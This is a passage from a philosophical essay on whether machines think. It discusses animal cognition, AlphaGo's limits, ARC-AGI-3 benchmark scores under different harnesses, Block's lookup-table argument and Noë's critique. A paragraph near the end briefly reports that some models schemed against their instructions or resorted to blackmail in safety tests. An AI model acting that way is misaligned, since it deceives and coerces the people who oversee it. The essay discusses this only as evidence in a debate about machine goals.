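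Halina explains that success of this kind suggests two abilities. The animal tries out actions in its head before acting, and it knows facts about objects that hold outside the present problem, such as that a foot can keep a string from slipping. People need the second ability too. In a classic experiment, participants had to fix a lit candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks. Few thought of tacking the box to the wall as a shelf, because they saw it only as a container for tacks.

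Animal behaviour that looks clever can have a simpler explanation, so researchers choose problems that the animals haven't practised and wouldn't meet in the wild. They can still be wrong, as they were with Betty, a New Caledonian crow at Oxford. In 2002 she was supposed to choose between a straight wire and a hooked one to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. Another crow flew off with the hooked wire, and Betty bent the straight one into a hook and got the food. She had no experience of wire, and one of the researchers suggested that she might understand hooks in a way not known in any animal except humans.

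Some of Betty's behaviour didn't fit this account. She sometimes bent a wire and then tried to use the straight end. In 2016 other researchers reported that wild New Caledonian crows make hooked tools naturally, so she may have been following an evolved routine. Halina notes that nobody has yet established whether the routine is fixed or flexible.

Halina judges that AlphaGo meets the standard for simulation, because its search tries out moves and can reject them before playing one. AlphaGo doesn't meet the standard for generality. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points earns extra points, and in the Korean variant *bangneki*, the loser pays a set amount for every ten points of the margin. A human player told either rule can adjust, but AlphaGo can't. Its successor AlphaZero used one learning method for chess, shogi and Go but had to train separately for each, and what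 it learned in one game didn't help it in another.

AlphaGo fails here partly because nobody can tell it about the corner rule. Its only input is the position in a standard game, and a person who didn't know the rule would play Tibetan Go badly too. A fairer test would change the rule without telling the person or AlphaGo and let both learn from the results. A good player would probably catch on within a few games, while AlphaGo would need retraining.

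### Games without instructions

Today's general models, unlike AlphaGo in 2016, can read a new rule, so a hard test of transfer has to withhold the rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, does this with simple games that the solver has not seen. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, an agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of actions it may take at each step. It is not told what the objects, the rules or even the goal are. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed on their first attempt, and 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as they did.

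ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the same model under two *harnesses*, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. The harness used by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The second also preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. Faisal (2026) adds the latest result in *ARC Prize 2026*.

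| Month in 2026 | Model | What it could keep between steps | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | Its notes | 0.51% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its notes | 7.78% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its notes | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Its reasoning | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Its reasoning | 100% |

Constantin (2026) gives the sceptical reading in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The harness clearly matters. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 when the model kept its reasoning and condensed long histories. But a memory doesn't contain the rules of an unfamiliar game. People who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and we wouldn't conclude that they couldn't transfer what they knew. The higher score seems the better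 measure, as long as the credit goes to the model and its memory together.

The agents' methods also resemble the abilities Halina looked for. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this method, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 together scored 99 per cent on the public games, though the stronger model replayed games on which the other had done badly, and the better score counted. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 per cent with a smaller model running offline on a single graphics card. That agent tests its guesses about the rules with short runs of actions and records in files which ones it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so whatever it learned about them came from playing.

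A model's training corresponds to the crow's natural habits. Keeping the test games secret prevents a model from memorising them, but developers could have trained on thousands of puzzles like the public examples once those were released. The more they did this, the weaker the scores are as evidence of transfer. Some practice doesn't rule out transfer, since human players have usually played other video games too, but nobody outside the companies knows how much practice the models had.

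Small puzzles also cover little of what happens in a life. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. So Descartes's prediction that machines would excel at some things and fail at others still describes the best models. It also describes people, most of whom would fail at Epoch's work without training. People and models should be compared on how quickly they learn something unfamiliar, and on games of this kind, the best models now learn about as efficiently as people.

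### A machine that looks up its answers

Suppose that a machine passed every test of this sort. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argues that it might still have no intelligence at all, because intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He imagines a machine that can hold any conversation lasting up to an hour:

1. Before the machine is switched on, a huge team of programmers writes down every possible hour-long conversation in which one side always replies sensibly.
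2. You type a sentence. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it.
3. It picks one of them at random and types out the second sentence.
4. You reply. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences, picks one and types out the fourth, and so on.

This machine never says anything foolish, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Similarly, someone could play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, but we would stop being impressed once we learned the method.

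The obvious objection is that nobody could build such a machine. Block does the arithmetic himself. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation uses 100 of them. The number of possible strings of sentences is then

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he needs the machine only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition, the idea that intelligence simply *is* the capacity to respond sensibly. If an unintelligent machine could have that capacity even in principle, the definition is wrong.

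That works against the definition, but the arithmetic also shows that no machine we could build would converse this well by looking up whole conversations. A machine couldn't play Go that way either, because Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions and the known universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. AlphaGo saw only a tiny fraction of those positions in training and could still judge the others. A language model might have 10¹² adjustable numbers, far too few to store every possible conversation. Such systems have to work out their answers from something much more compact than a list.

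Block also makes an exception for machines that learn. He says that if engineers build in general ways of learning and solving problems, the resulting intelligence belongs to the machine, just as ours belongs to us and not to the parents who raised us. This answers the complaint that AI only displays its programmers' intelligence, and it is a better answer than most defenders of AI give.

Learned models do store some passages, though, including parts of *Harry Potter*, as Carchidi mentions, and Block's criticism is fair for those. We have to ask separately whether each impressive output was stored. The unit distance disproof as a whole can't have been stored, since nobody had written one, but some of its steps may have been.

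Showing that a system isn't a lookup table doesn't show that it is intelligent. Block describes a computer that tracks every particle in your body to calculate what you would type. He offers the opinion that this machine isn't intelligent either. That is doubtful, because the computer would go through every step your brain does, in far more detail than necessary. Block admits that he cannot say how rich a system's processing must be for it to be intelligent. His argument therefore excludes a machine that nobody can build, but it doesn't settle whether existing machines are intelligent.

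### Creation without a mind

If Betty the crow bent her wire into a hook by following an evolved routine, she didn't think of the hook herself. Natural selection had favored making hooks long before any crow saw a wire. Evolution produces new and effective designs on an enormous scale, but few people think it has a mind.

Whether it is also creative depends on the definition. Arnheim and Boden say it is. Gaut and others who accept the agency condition would disagree, since they deny that even a unique snowflake is creative (an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

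Neither side can use creativity to prove that a machine has a mind. If evolution is creative, something can be creative without a mind. If only agents can be creative, evolution is no longer a counterexample, but we then have to establish that a machine is an agent before we can call it creative. We would have to know much of what we were trying to prove. (A defender of the agency condition could say that there are agents without minds, but then the proof fails again.)

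Creativity could still be evidence of a mind, in the way that a fever is evidence of flu although other illnesses cause fevers too. How strong the evidence is depends on how well the other explanations account for it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the behaviour with understanding ÷ chance without it).

Invented numbers can illustrate Betty's case. Suppose you start with odds of 10 to 1 against crows understanding hooks. You estimate that a crow that understood them would bend the wire half the time, and one that didn't would bend it once in a hundred times. Seeing Betty bend it multiplies the odds of understanding by 0.5 ÷ 0.01 = 50, making them 5 to 1 in favor. Then you learn that wild crows make hooks anyway, so you raise the chance without understanding to, say, one in four. The multiplier falls to 2, and the same act now leaves the odds at 5 to 1 against understanding.

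For a machine, the explanations to rule out include copying, help from people, luck, and blind trial and error on a huge scale. We know that blind variation and a score produced the evolved antenna, so the last of these applies to it. All four fit the agents in ARC-AGI-3 less well. Nobody helped them during the games, the hidden games were not available to copy, and luck doesn't explain success on level after level. Blind trial and error would take many more actions than a person needs, but ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. (Constantin says ARC Prize revised five of its figures after publication, so the exact percentage may not be reliable.) The best remaining explanation is that the agent represents the rules of the game and uses them to choose its actions.

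Training is roughly blind trial and error on a huge scale, but that doesn't show that the trained system lacks understanding. Evolution also produced human brains without foresight, and we don't conclude that brains can't understand anything. A mindless process can produce something with or without a mind, so we have to look at what it produced.

Ruling out the alternatives shows only that the agent has representations. McCarthy would call a stored rule a belief if the agent acts on it and drops it when it proves false. Block might first want to know more about how the agent processes information. Watching more games would not settle that disagreement, because McCarthy and Block already agree on how the agent plays.

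### A pebble in the shoe

The philosopher Alva Noë, in *Rage against the machine*, thinks that even this much is a mistake, because computers "don't actually do anything". He describes people as always disturbed by something and always changing what they do because of it. Learning the piano means struggling with a machine that wasn't made for your hands, and music comes partly out of that struggle. People also argue about how to talk, and change the language as they go. Noë thinks Turing hid all this by replacing speech with typed messages and life with games that have settled scoring. In Noë's view, computers make moves in games that exist because of our concerns, but they have no concerns of their own, make no new games and "invent no new language".

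Two of these claims, about games and language, can be checked. In the late 2000s Cameron Browne's program Ludi invented the board game Yavalath, in which four in a row wins but three in a row loses, and a publisher sold it. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra developed its own shorthand for keeping track of the games it was playing and planning its actions. Noë could fairly reply that Browne wrote the standards by which Ludi judged its games, and that a private shorthand is not a language that speakers quarrel over and change together. But he would then be claiming that nothing about the new games or notations matters to the machines, rather than that machines don't make any.

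Researchers have reported that some models schemed against their instructions or resorted to blackmail in safety tests, which looks like evidence that something does matter to them. Carchidi, who would side with Noë here, answers that such a model is merely malfunctioning, since its output is still a product of the test. But calling the behaviour a malfunction doesn't explain it. If a model protected the same goal in many situations, whatever its users asked for, it would be natural to say that the goal was its own, at least in the sense that it guided the model's behaviour and no user had set it. A few staged tests can't show that, and even a stable goal might not be a concern in Noë's sense, because failing might not bother the model.

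Noë convincingly describes how much people care about what they do, and he gives good reasons to doubt that a chatbot cares about anything, but he assumes, without showing it, that thinking requires caring. A bored clerk can add up a column of figures correctly without caring about the total, which suggests that thinking about something doesn't require caring about it. Noë could answer that the clerk still cares about getting home, and wouldn't be adding up figures at all otherwise. Every human thinker has concerns of that sort, so we can't learn from examples of human thought whether thinking is possible without them.
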